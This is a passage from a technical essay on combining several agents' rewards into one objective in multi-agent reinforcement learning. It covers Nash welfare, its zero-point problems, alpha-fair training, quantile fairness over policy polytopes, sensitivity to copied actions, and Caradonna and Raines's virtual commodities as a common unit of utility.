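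In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate reward function for each party and then choose one policy for all of them. In their introductory example, three options give two parties rewards of (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the Nash product selects the compromise. If the second party's rewards were all higher by 1, the products would be 1, 0.75 and 0, and the first party's favourite would win. Comparisons between options fit both versions equally well, so they can't determine where zero should be. Setting it at each party's least preferred option, as the example does, is a choice about how to compare the parties.

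Random policies are easy to simulate, but their returns depend on the list of available actions. If a designer gives B a new way to crash, random play becomes worse for B. B's gains over random play then grow under every joint policy, and each additional point for B counts for less. The policy w had the same effect on range normalization.

Non-participation is a suitable zero point for agents whose owners could withdraw them. The designer has to specify what the remaining agents do after a withdrawal and which costs continue. Shilov and colleagues use "no water" as the benchmark for farmers and deliberately ignore farmers' spending at the start of each season. If that spending were subtracted from the gains, each farmer would first receive enough water to break even, and only the remaining water would be divided according to water rights. The regulator would then need to know how much each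 farmer earns per unit of water, which the Nash product was supposed to make unnecessary.

For traffic, they use the delays that commuters experience without any control, since these delays would continue if negotiations over a new policy failed. A policy with positive gains for everyone is then better for all of them than the status quo. But a reference point based on equilibrium play also includes the inequalities of the status quo. If one agent has learned to keep the others away from the apples, its reference return is high and theirs are low, so maximizing the Nash product preserves much of its advantage. Many games, such as the one about concerts, also have several equilibria to choose from.

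An agent's guaranteed minimum is the highest return it can secure whatever the others do. This number is unique, but calculating it means assuming that the others would harm the agent even if doing so lowered their own returns. To estimate it, a designer has to train each agent against all the others acting as a single opponent. In his second paper on bargaining, from 1953, Nash treats threats more realistically by letting each side choose what it will do if the talks fail.

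Of these candidates, non-participation is probably the easiest to defend when agents act for people or firms, because someone could choose it. For agents that exist only inside one training run, "non-participation" may not refer to anything, and then setting the zero point amounts to choosing a welfare weight.

### Zero and negative gains

Two negative gains have a positive product, so a joint policy that gave (−5, −5) would score 25, more than x. Designers who use Nash welfare therefore consider only joint policies under which every agent gains, but there may be no such policy. In traffic, for instance, returns that penalize minutes of delay are never positive, so zero can't be the reference point.

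Gains of zero cause a different problem, because a single one makes the whole product 0. Suppose a third agent, C, gains nothing under x and y and 0.001 under z. The products for x and y are then 0, so z wins with 0.007, although it is by far the worst policy for A. If C gained nothing under z either, all three policies would tie at 0.

Weymark and Tsui prove that when utilities can be zero, no continuous ranking both satisfies strong Pareto and is unaffected by changing each agent's unit separately. Such a ranking would place (0, 7) above (0, 5) by strong Pareto. But among positive gains it would follow a product, and with equal exponents it would place (2e, 5) above (e, 7) for every positive e, because 10e is more than 7e. As e approaches zero, continuity implies that (0, 5) is at least as good as (0, 7), a contradiction. (With other exponents, a larger multiple of e works.) The same problem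 affects Mandal and Gan's axioms because their rewards may be zero, so the product satisfies their version of strong Pareto only if every agent's expected return is positive.

The result is worse if utilities can be negative. Changes of unit can turn (5, −1) into any pair with A above zero and B below it, but they leave (0, 0) unchanged. All such pairs must therefore rank the same way against (0, 0). They can't all tie with it, because (6, −0.5) is better than (5, −1) for both agents. So either any gain for A, however small, outweighs any loss for B, or any loss for B, however small, outweighs any gain for A. Weymark and Tsui show that if the ranking is continuous and satisfies weak Pareto, one agent's utility alone determines it, which makes that agent a full dictator. Nebel's *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (2023) gives a simpler proof.

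A designer can rank joint policies by how many agents gain and use the product of the gains only to break ties, but then an arbitrarily small change in one agent's return can reverse the ranking. Adding a small constant to every gain avoids this, but makes the ranking depend on the units of each agent's return again.

### Shapley's observation

Suppose the agents can also use a lottery, a shared random draw at the start of an episode that selects the joint policy. Playing x with probability p and y otherwise gives expected returns of (6 + 4p, 5 − 3p), and their product is

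30 + 2p − 12p²

The product is highest at p = 1/12, when the lottery plays x with probability 1/12 and y with probability 11/12. The expected returns are then about (6.33, 4.75) and their product is about 30.08, slightly more than y alone gives. Including z would lower the product.

At this lottery, A's return is 4/3 times B's. If 4/3 is also the exchange rate, the weighted sum A + (4/3)B is 12.67 for x, y and every mixture of the two, and 10.33 for z, so the lottery maximizes the weighted sum. It also makes the weighted gains equal, since 4/3 of B's 4.75 is A's 6.33.

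Shapley based a general theory on this coincidence, in which an outcome is acceptable only if some set of scaling factors makes it both equitable and efficient, meaning that it maximizes the total. Aumann calls these factors "comparison weights" and notes that Nash's bargaining solutions of 1950 and 1953 are both instances of Shapley's value for games.

The connection is easy to prove in one direction: an outcome that maximizes a weighted sum of gains and also makes the weighted gains equal must maximize the Nash product. No other outcome has a higher weighted sum, and positive numbers with a fixed sum have the highest product when they are equal, so no other outcome has a higher product of weighted gains. That product is the Nash product multiplied by the product of the weights, which is constant, so the same outcome maximizes both.

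The exchange rate of 4/3 between A and B is a result of the calculation and need not be the true one. Shapley describes such comparisons as implicit in the solution, and they change with the options and the reference point. For example, after B's designer adds 6 to B's returns, x has the highest product even among lotteries, and the exchange rate that equalizes the gains is 10/8. Nash welfare is therefore a sum in a common unit that varies with the situation, and someone still has to justify that unit.

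Engineers who allocate capacity in communication networks call this outcome proportionally fair. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome as proportionally fair if the agents' percentage changes sum to zero or less in a move to any other feasible outcome. The lottery meets this condition. Moving from it to x gives A 58 percent more and B 58 percent less, and moving from it to z gives A 84 percent less and B 47 percent more. Outcome y fails the condition because moving from y to x gives A 67 percent more and B 60 percent less, which is a positive sum. This is why y stops being the best choice once lotteries are possible.

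If returns can't be negative, the definition also guarantees each of n agents at least 1/n of the highest return it could get under any policy. This is because the ratios of the agents' returns under any other policy to their returns at the proportionally fair outcome add up to at most n, so no single ratio exceeds n. In the running example, A gets 6.33 out of a possible 10 and B gets 4.75 out of 7, both more than half. Mandal and Gan prove a version of this that compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest minimum, and show that the factor 1/n can't be improved.

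### Dividing by an agent's own return

Learning algorithms usually maximize the sum of the logarithms instead of the product, because the gradient is simpler. With the reference point at zero, the chain rule gives

∇ log Jᵢ = ∇Jᵢ / Jᵢ

Maximizing Nash welfare is therefore another kind of normalization, in which each agent's gradient is divided by the agent's own return instead of its standard deviation. For two agents, the update is

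∇J_A/J_A + ∇J_B/J_B = (1/J_A) (∇J_A + (J_A/J_B) ∇J_B)

so the exchange rate is k = J_A/J_B at the current policy. Under x, k is 5. Since this is more than 4/3, the update shifts probability from x towards y. Under y, k is 1.2, which is less than 4/3, so the update shifts some probability back towards x. The two forces balance at the lottery, where k is exactly 4/3.

The weights vary during training, as they do when dividing by standard deviations, but the updates always follow the gradient of one fixed welfare function. Random traffic that changes only the spread of B's returns does not affect k. For other values of α, the algorithm divides by Jᵢ^α, and k becomes (J_A/J_B)^α.

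In practice, the algorithm divides by an estimate of each agent's return. An agent that has collected almost no reward so far therefore gets a very large weight, and a small error in its estimated return causes a large error in the update.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

The calculations above multiply expected returns. As with the minimum, averaging the welfare of each episode instead can change the ranking.

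In an example by Fan and colleagues, one policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), and their geometric mean is 0.5. But in every episode one of the users gets nothing, so the geometric mean of each episode's returns is 0. Another policy always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The first policy therefore has higher welfare of expected returns than the second, but lower expected welfare.

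The lottery between x and y is also less attractive when welfare is calculated for each episode. If welfare is the geometric mean of expected returns, the lottery is slightly better than y, at 5.485 compared with 5.477. If welfare is instead calculated for each episode and then averaged, weighting x and y by their probabilities, the lottery scores 5.39 and y is better.

According to Kim and colleagues, expected welfare suits cases where a single run matters most, and the welfare of expected returns suits systems whose rewards accumulate over many runs. A user who gets nothing today may not mind if they get plenty tomorrow, but a patient who gets nothing in a one-off emergency would.

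Expected welfare also depends on the formula. The product and the geometric mean always rank expected returns the same way, but their averages over outcomes can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives two agents returns of either (1, 1) or (9, 9) with equal probability, and another always gives them (6, 6). The average product is 41 for the first policy and 36 for the second, but the average geometric mean is 5 for the first and 6 for the second. Changing an agent's units doesn't change how either formula ranks policies, so scale invariance doesn't help to choose between them.

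Maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally hard even if nothing in the environment is random. Fan and colleagues prove this by turning the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a reinforcement learning task, where each state presents one item and each action gives that item to one user. Getting within a certain constant factor of the best geometric mean is NP-hard for such divisions, and therefore for policies. The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximize, because a policy can give each user a probability of receiving an item.

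When the goal is to maximize expected welfare, the best action can also depend on what each user has already received. An assistant that buys dessert for a household should consider whose favourite it bought last week. Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, adds each user's past rewards to their predicted future return and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. They prove that the algorithm converges, but not that it finds the best policy. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher expected Nash welfare than both the best fixed weighting of the users and a version that ignored past rewards.

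### Learning with Nash and alpha-fair objectives

Mandal and Gan study how quickly a program can learn the policy that maximizes the welfare of agents' expected returns in an unknown environment. They measure regret, the total shortfall in welfare over all training episodes compared with the best policy. With n agents and episodes of H steps, their bound on regret grows in proportion to H² when welfare is the minimum expected return, and to nH^(n+1) when it is the Nash product. They also prove that exponential growth in n is unavoidable for the product.

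Part of this growth comes from expressing welfare as a product of returns. Each agent can earn up to 1 per step, so over H steps the product of the n agents' returns can be as large as Hⁿ. Dividing the upper bound by Hⁿ leaves nH, which isn't exponential in n. But if the best achievable product is far below Hⁿ, the shortfall relative to that product can still be large.

In the experiments of Xu, Braud and colleagues, seven agents played CleanUp, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. The agents all maximized either the sum of their returns or the sum of the logarithms of their returns. The second objective is equivalent to Nash welfare. By the end of training, the agents with the logarithmic objective collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. The agents that maximized the sum of returns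 collected about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest.

The agents trained on the sum did worse even when measured by the sum, so this result shows that the training method failed to maximize it. The result can't show that Nash welfare is a better measure of welfare. Xu, Braud and colleagues suggest that the method failed because, when all agents share the total reward, an agent's training signal consists mostly of rewards that have little to do with its own actions. Dividing by each agent's return reduces this effect.

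They also tried intermediate objectives, in which an agent maximizes the logarithm of its own return plus a fraction of the logarithms of the other agents' returns. With their main algorithm, the harvest was largest when this fraction was 0.7 and smallest when it was 1, which is pure Nash welfare.

Apples bring positive rewards, so in CleanUp the zero is simply an episode without apples. The choice is less obvious in the one-shot dilemmas that the same paper analyses. There, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the fraction is at least

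log(T/R) / log(R/S)

where R is each player's payoff from mutual cooperation, T is the payoff for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. A change of unit cancels in both ratios, but a change of zero doesn't. Take the prisoner's dilemma in which these payoffs are 3, 5 and 0. If every payoff rises by 1, the threshold is 0.29, and if every payoff rises by 10, it is 0.55. The paper's general definition subtracts the lowest payoff in the game before taking logarithms. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone cooperator's payoff then becomes 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, and any positive fraction is enough to sustain cooperation. The proof avoids this case by assuming positive payoffs.

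*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), the four researchers' next paper, addresses the lack of guarantees for their earlier training method. It combines the alpha-fair family with trust-region learning, which limits how far a policy can move in one update. The agents update one after another, each taking the earlier updates into account. In the idealized version of the algorithm, welfare never falls from one round to the next, and the joint policies approach Nash equilibria. These are equilibria of a game in which every agent maximizes the group's welfare, so a selfish agent might still want to deviate.

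The objective calculates welfare from the agents' expected returns for each starting state, then averages that welfare over starting states. It therefore falls between Fan and colleagues' two alternatives. If an agent collects little whenever it starts far from the apples, better luck in other episodes doesn't fully compensate. But bad luck after the start is averaged out before the algorithm calculates welfare.

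Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in CleanUp and Harvest. In Harvest, their algorithms collected slightly more apples than trust-region methods that maximized the sum, and shared them more equally. In CleanUp they collected barely more, and the simpler algorithm from the earlier paper seemed to do better. The large gap between 120 and 40 apples didn't reappear when better algorithms maximized the sum, although the episodes were also longer. Higher values of α generally led to more equal outcomes. The shaded bands in the plots show variation within a window of training, not between separate runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

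Training became unstable when α was above 1. Successful agents then get almost no weight, and the updates depend mainly on the agents that learn worst. If those agents stop exploring, the others get little useful guidance. In CleanUp, one version with α = 1.5 repeatedly lost much of its harvest during training. Smaller policy updates partly solved the problem.

The theory requires positive rewards, and the algorithm adds a constant ν = 0.1 to every expected return to avoid dividing by zero. This is equivalent to setting each agent's reference point at −0.1. The network that predicts returns can only output positive numbers, so the program would run without an error even if negative returns made the objective meaningless.

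The constant ν hardly matters when returns are much larger than 0.1, but when they are much smaller, log(ν + J) is nearly linear in J and the objective behaves like a plain sum. In the running example with α = 1, ν would change the choice from y to x if both agents' rewards were divided by any number above 100.

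## Ranking joint policies by votes instead of returns

Nash welfare does not need a common unit for the agents' returns, but it still needs a zero point for each agent. A designer can avoid choosing either by using only the order in which each agent ranks the joint policies, because no positive affine transformation of an agent's returns changes that order. The designer then treats each ranking as a vote and uses a voting rule in place of the welfare function.

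In the running example, A prefers x to y to z, and B has the opposite order. The Borda count gives a policy one point for each policy ranked below it, so x gets 2 points from A, y gets 1 from each agent, and z gets 2 from B, and all three tie. The returns at least show that y is a reasonable compromise. The rankings don't, because they would be the same if y gave (1.01, 2.01), which is barely better for either agent than its worst outcome.

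Adding w, which both agents rank last, gives x, y and z two more points each, so they still tie. The Borda count is thus less sensitive to w than range normalization is, but it is sensitive to near copies. If the designer instead of w adds a policy with returns of (0.9, 6.9), slightly worse than z for both agents, z wins with 4 points against 3 each for x and y. If the added policy is a near copy of y, with returns of (5.9, 4.9), y wins.

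A designer could also use the margins of pairwise votes, which are all zero here. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) studies agents that learn from such margins. The margins can form cycles, so there may be no reward function that reproduces them.

### Ranks as shares of a space of policies

A real environment has far too many policies to list, and infinitely many if policies can be random. Alamdari and colleagues therefore replace counting with volume. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the fraction of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted if the returns are. An agent's expected return is then a weighted sum of its rewards:

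Jᵢ(π) = Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

The possible occupancy measures are non-negative and satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances the time spent in the state against the flow into it. They form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. An agent's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume that it likes no better than that policy. (When several agents act at once, each "action" is a joint action.)

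Suppose a problem has a single state and three actions, x, y and z. A policy consists of three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with x, y and z at its corners. A values y as much as a lottery that plays x with probability 5/9 and z otherwise. The policies that A likes as much as y therefore lie on a line from corner y to the point 5/9 of the way from z to x. This line cuts off 5/9 of the triangle on z's side, so A's rank for y is 5/9. By the same reasoning, B's rank for y is 3/5.

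The tie is now broken, because the ranks add up to 1.16 for y and 1 each for x and z, the same totals as with range normalization. If y gave (1.01, 2.01), its ranks would add up to about 0.003. So an agent's ranking of lotteries, unlike its ranking of x, y and z, contains the ratios between its own gains and losses.

With w as a fourth action, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the sums are 1.72 for x, 1.79 for y and 1.02 for z. Policy y still beats x, whereas under range normalization the best policy changes to x. A lottery that plays x a third of the time and y otherwise has a sum of 1.85, slightly higher than y's.

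The method assumes that all agents have the same discount factor, since d depends on it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong when discount factors differ. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for one day and then working forever has the highest total value, 3.20. But the next day the same plan is best again, so an agent that replans daily never works and gets 1.00. The paper proves that, under standard axioms of rational choice, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine such objectives consistently over time.

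### Quantile fairness

A policy is q-quantile fair if every agent's rank for it is at least q. The max-quantile rule chooses the policy with the highest q, so it maximizes the lowest rank. The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* by Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues (2023), who divide indivisible goods and compare each agent's bundle with a random one. They also interpret the idea as giving every agent a veto list of the same length.

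Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves q = 1/e, or about 37 percent, however many agents there are. This policy is the polytope's centroid, the average of all its points. The policies that an agent likes no better than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through the centroid. Branko Grünbaum published a theorem in 1960 showing that any such cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

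No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are one state, ℓ actions and ℓ agents, and each action harms a different agent and doesn't affect the others. Under any policy, some action has a probability of at least 1/ℓ. The agent harmed by that action likes a policy no better only if it gives the action at least the same probability. The policies that give the action a probability of at least 1/ℓ form a copy of the polytope, shrunk by a factor of 1 − 1/ℓ in each of its ℓ − 1 dimensions. The agent's rank is therefore at most

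(1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1)

which falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows.

The theorem is correct, but the example in its published proof has the rewards reversed. Each action there benefits one agent, and the proof measures the share of policies that the agent likes better instead of the share it likes no better. With those rewards, choosing all actions equally often achieves a q of about 63 percent when ℓ is large.

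The centroid ignores the agents' preferences, so a better policy usually exists. The max-quantile algorithm finds one in three steps:

1. It picks a value of q and finds the return that has rank q for each agent, using estimates of volume.
2. It solves a linear program to check whether any policy gives every agent at least that return.
3. It raises q if such a policy exists, lowers it if not, and repeats.

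In the triangle, the result is a lottery that plays y 98 percent of the time and x 2 percent, and both agents rank it at 0.57. Adding w, which nobody wants, raises the probability of x to 25 percent. This still shifts the result towards A, though less abruptly than under range normalization.

Several policies can share the highest q. Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest sum of returns, but that choice depends on the agents' units unless the designer normalizes the returns first. Comparing the second-lowest ranks instead would avoid this dependence.

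### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues test these rules in a simulation with five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in an incident. At each step, a controller can do nothing or monitor one warehouse, which returns that warehouse to normal. An unmonitored warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points, multiplied by its own scale factor, for each unmonitored incident there. With five agents, the scale factors range from 0.25 to 5, so one agent's losses can count 20 times as much as another's in a plain sum.

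In one scenario, each of five agents cares about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents care about random subsets of the warehouses. The table shows averages over ten simulated environments. The approval rules choose the policy that the most agents rank at or above a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
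|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Minimum return | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval at 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five agents, the sum did little for one of them, while max-quantile gave all five similar results. With ten agents, max-quantile again gave the most equal results, but the Borda count and both approval rules had slightly higher Nash welfare.

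Both measures use range-normalized returns, whereas the sum and minimum rules used raw returns. The scale factors were random, so rules that depend on them were bound to do badly on measures that remove them. Nash welfare was also used only to evaluate the rules, not as one of them. A rule that maximized the product of the range-normalized returns would by definition have had the highest Nash welfare in the table. The experiment therefore shows that raw returns with arbitrary units are a poor basis for choosing a joint policy, but it doesn't show that votes are better than normalized returns.

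In practice, the two approaches may be similar. To estimate the ranks, Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each agent's returns. If these curves differ only in their centre and width, an agent's ranking of a policy depends on how many standard deviations the policy's return is above the average for random policies. Max-quantile then maximizes the smallest variance-normalized return. In an environment with 243 states, good policies are probably much better than any of the random ones, so their ranks would depend on how the curve extends beyond the sample.

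### Copied actions

Volume depends on how the designer has described the actions, although it seems neutral because it favours no particular policy. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, one giving a return of 1 to agent A and 0 to agent B, and the other doing the reverse. Let p be the probability of the action that benefits A. Under a uniform distribution over policies, A's rank is p and B's is 1 − p, so max-quantile sets p to 0.5.

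Now split B's action into two commands that do exactly the same thing. The polytope changes from a line segment to a triangle. The policies that play A's action with a probability of at least p form a smaller triangle, whose sides are 1 − p times as long, so its share of the area is (1 − p)². B likes these policies no better than the current one, so this share is B's rank. A's rank is the rest, 1 − (1 − p)². The lower rank is highest when the two are equal:

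(1 − p)² = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293

A's action loses two fifths of its probability although the agents' interests and the possible outcomes haven't changed. With ten copies of B's action, p falls to 0.067. The minimum or product of range-normalized returns would keep p at 0.5, because copies don't change any agent's range. The Borda count can't determine p, because the two agents' ranks always add up to 1.

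This happens because a random policy now plays one of B's two commands two thirds of the time on average. That improves B's typical outcome, so B needs a better result to reach the same rank. A designer could cause this by accident, for example by giving one robot finer speed settings than another.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) select a statement that a divided population can accept. Their rule lets any 30 percent of voters, for example, jointly veto 30 percent of the statements. They explicitly choose the measure of how much each statement counts, which is a probability distribution such as the output of a language model. In one proof, half the voters prefer one statement and half prefer another, and the distribution alone determines which survives. They conclude that the voters must find the distribution broadly acceptable.

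They also argue that a uniform distribution can be a poor choice. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one likes only 1, the voters could end up vetoing both 0 and 1, because single points have no volume. One of their remedies weights each option by the voters' average utility, after scaling every voter's utilities to add up to one. But this scaling is the kind of normalization that voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

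When goods are divided, the meaning of a percentile also depends on the distribution it comes from. Babichenko and colleagues could guarantee every agent a bundle at the 18th percentile of random bundles only by assuming a conjecture in combinatorics. Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible*, guarantee about the 99.6th percentile without a conjecture, but their random bundles contain each good with 1/250 of the original probability. If there are many goods and an agent cares only how many it gets, the 18th percentile of the original distribution is close to an equal share, while the 99.6th percentile of the thinned distribution is about 1/250 of an equal share.

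### Correcting for copies

Training language models on human comparisons raises a similar problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the standard method ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a random alternative, which amounts to a Borda count. Near copies among the alternatives can therefore change the learned rewards. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) give less weight to responses that resemble many others, and prove that adding near copies then has little effect.

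The same idea would restore p to 0.5 in the two-action problem, since B's two commands would count as one. When actions are similar but not identical, the designer must choose a measure of similarity. The designer could also spread the probability evenly over the attainable pairs of returns instead of over policies. Copies add no new pairs, and changing an agent's unit or zero doesn't change the relative size of any region. However, adding a third agent could then change how A and B rank the same policies.

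The rule in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) doesn't require comparing the scale of agents' returns. Each of N agents controls 1/N of the total probability and assigns it to its favourite actions. Duplicating B's action leaves A's share at one half. But the rule can't choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. In the running example, it tosses a coin between x and z, although y is better for both agents than the coin toss. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they consider equal influence valuable in itself.

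### Trivial and vital preferences

Like range normalization, max-quantile doesn't account for one agent really having more at stake. In the original two-action problem, its chosen policy would play each action half the time even if A's action delivered a patient's medicine and B's delivered a newspaper.

Caiata and colleagues give an example in which one agent gets 1 from its favourite action and 0.99 from the other, while a second agent gets 0 and 1 from the same two actions. Giving the agents equal influence means playing each action half the time. Compared with always playing the second agent's favourite, this raises the first agent's average return by 0.005 and lowers the second's by 0.5.

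In their 7,776 simulated problems, equal influence still achieved 97 percent of the highest possible sum on average. But they drew every agent's rewards from the same distribution, so no agent systematically had more at stake than the others. The shortfall could be much larger where stakes differ.

Ranks by volume also distort the size of an agent's own gains. After B's action is split in two, raising the probability of A's action from 0 to 0.1 raises A's rank by 0.19, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 raises the rank by only 0.01, even though the two changes are worth the same to A.

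*Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) shows that ignoring stakes can substantially reduce welfare even when the designer knows how they are distributed. In one example, three voters decide whether to adopt a proposal. Two have high stakes, and each is about equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. The third is about equally likely to gain or lose 1. The best rule that uses only the number of votes in favour requires unanimity and gives an expected total gain of about 2.6. Adopting the proposal whenever both high-stakes voters benefit would raise this to 5, but the designer would need to know which voters have high stakes, and those with low stakes have a reason to exaggerate them.

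## A common unit from outside, and partial comparability

Votes and normalized returns both leave out how much each agent has at stake. To account for stakes, a designer needs a unit from outside the reward functions that can measure both a point of A's return and a point of B's.

### When every reward counts the same thing

Returns are easiest to compare when all the rewards measure the same transferable thing. Two trading programs may both be rewarded in dollars of profit, or every robot in a fleet may lose reward in proportion to the energy it draws. If A's programmer records dollars and B's records cents, then k is 0.01. Anyone can check this value in the code, and adding a disastrous policy such as w doesn't change it.

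Few rewards are this simple. If B also gets a bonus for exploring, the designer has to subtract the bonus before adding the returns. The agents also need to have the same discount factor.

Even when returns share a common unit, each unit may not matter equally to everyone. A unit of energy matters more to a robot whose battery is nearly empty. Sen points out in his Nobel lecture that people likewise differ in how well they can turn resources into a good life. Someone with a disability may get less out of each dollar. Adding up dollars ignores this difference, and maximizing the sum of utilities gives that person fewer dollars, because the money produces more utility elsewhere. A designer who wants everyone to live equally well would give that person more. If one company owns both trading programs, these differences don't matter, because the company receives the total.

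### Virtual commodities

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, published in August 2026, the economists Peter Caradonna and Zachary Raines extend a common unit of utility to settings where there is nothing to transfer. They start from people whose utility is an amount of money plus some function of everything else. Giving each person t more dollars raises everyone's utility by t. Money matters here only as the operation "add t dollars", so they keep the operation without requiring money.

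A virtual commodity is a family of transformations φₜ, one for each amount t, that turn one state of the world into another. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same result as adding 5. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(p)) = u(p) + t

for every state p and every feasible t. A list of utility functions is interpersonally comparable if one virtual commodity is a unit for all of them. The same change to the world then raises everyone's utility by the same number.

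Choosing a commodity fixes each agent's utility function up to an added constant. The only rescalings that always preserve comparability are those that Sen's unit comparability permits. Caradonna and Raines then add IIA, strong Pareto and anonymity, and prove that the group must rank states by the sum of the agents' utilities. Their proof closely follows that of d'Aspremont and Gevers, who assumed a common unit. Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as amounts of one thing, not that they measure what anyone feels.

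They also give a test based on the gradients of the utility functions. Apart from a regularity condition, the utilities are comparable exactly when, at every state, moving in some direction raises all of them at the same positive rate.

This test is too easy for A and B to pass. If their gradients don't lie along the same line, some direction always raises both returns at the same rate, whatever scales the designers chose. A's return and k times B's return pass for any positive k, and so do the cube of A's return and the square root of B's. The test can fail only where some agent's gradient is a linear combination of the others', and a system with a few agents and thousands of adjustable policy parameters may have no such point. The definition therefore probably excludes very little for most multi-agent systems.

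### Three welfare functions as sums in different units

The choice of commodity determines which sum the group should maximize. Suppose a shared random draw picks the joint policy, so the states are lotteries over x, y and z. One kind of commodity, a translation, moves probability from some policies to others in fixed proportions.

For example, suppose the commodity moves probability from an even mixture of x and z to y. Moving all the probability raises A's return from 5.5 to 6 and B's from 4.5 to 5. Both gain 0.5, so k is 1 and x has the highest sum. The table shows how the result changes with the mixture.

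| Share of x in the mixture of x and z | A's gain from moving to y | B's gain from moving to y | k | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | x |
| 47% | 0.77 | 0.35 | 2.2 | y |
| 45% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 3.8 | z |

As the share ranges from 40 to about 56 percent, k takes every positive value. Each positive k gives one of the weighted sums in Harsanyi's theorem. According to Caradonna and Raines, the theorem does not determine the weights because probability could move in many directions.

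Relative utilitarianism, the sum of range-normalized utilities, results when the common unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best. Caradonna and Raines derive it for lotteries over amounts of money, where everyone agrees which prize is best and which is worst. A and B disagree about both. Adding w gives them a common worst policy but no common best one. A translation can produce the range-normalized rate of 10/27, for instance a move from w to a mixture of 64 percent x and 36 percent y, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose that move as the unit.

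Nash welfare needs another kind of commodity, a dilation, which stretches lotteries away from the worst option, w. An even mixture of w and x gives A and B gains over w of 5 and 11. Removing w from the mixture doubles both gains, to 10 and 22, which adds log 2 to the logarithm of each. The logarithms of the gains are therefore comparable, and maximizing their sum maximizes the Nash product.

When there is at least one more agent than the lottery space has dimensions, and the agents' preferences are sufficiently varied, the only other common units combine a translation with a dilation. Even with only three policies, A and B would need a third agent to meet this condition. The result explains how three welfare functions can each be a sum and still disagree. It doesn't determine which unit to use, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing one requires further economic or ethical reasons.

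Their tax example shows that the choice of unit can change which policy looks better, even when money is available as a unit. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. If the unit is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, taxing the first good causes a smaller total welfare loss than taxing the second, 0.65 against 0.88. Economists often use a "money metric" instead, the income a household would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as it is. By that measure, taxing the first good causes the larger loss, 1.55 against 1.31.

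Caradonna and Raines show that these money metrics fail the gradient test, so they have no common unit. But the proportional unit isn't neutral. It counts each of the richer household's dollars as half a dollar, and that household spends 80 percent of its income on the first good. If every dollar lost at current prices counted equally, the two taxes would rank equally.

### Which policy spaces qualify

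The theory assumes that the states form an open, convex region with at least two dimensions, and that every utility function is smooth and has a nonzero gradient everywhere. A finite list of joint policies doesn't qualify, because one can't add a small amount of anything to x.

Lotteries that give every joint policy positive probability qualify, as long as each agent's return varies with the probabilities. So do the occupancy measures of a single controller, excluding the boundary of their polytope, because returns are linear in them too. The three pure policies lie on the boundary of the lottery space, but the sum extends to them.

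Agents that randomize independently can violate the assumptions. In the concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, the gradient of the first player's expected payoff is zero when both players choose Bach with probability 1/3, and the second player's is zero when both choose it with probability 2/3. At such a point, no smooth change raises that player's payoff at a steady rate, so no virtual commodity can serve as its unit. Neural network parameters have the same problem wherever an agent's return peaks, which is where a designer hopes training will end. The theory suits central controllers and shared lotteries much better than separately trained networks.

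### What Harsanyi's weights contain

Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum from expected utility theory and a Pareto condition for lotteries, without naming a unit.

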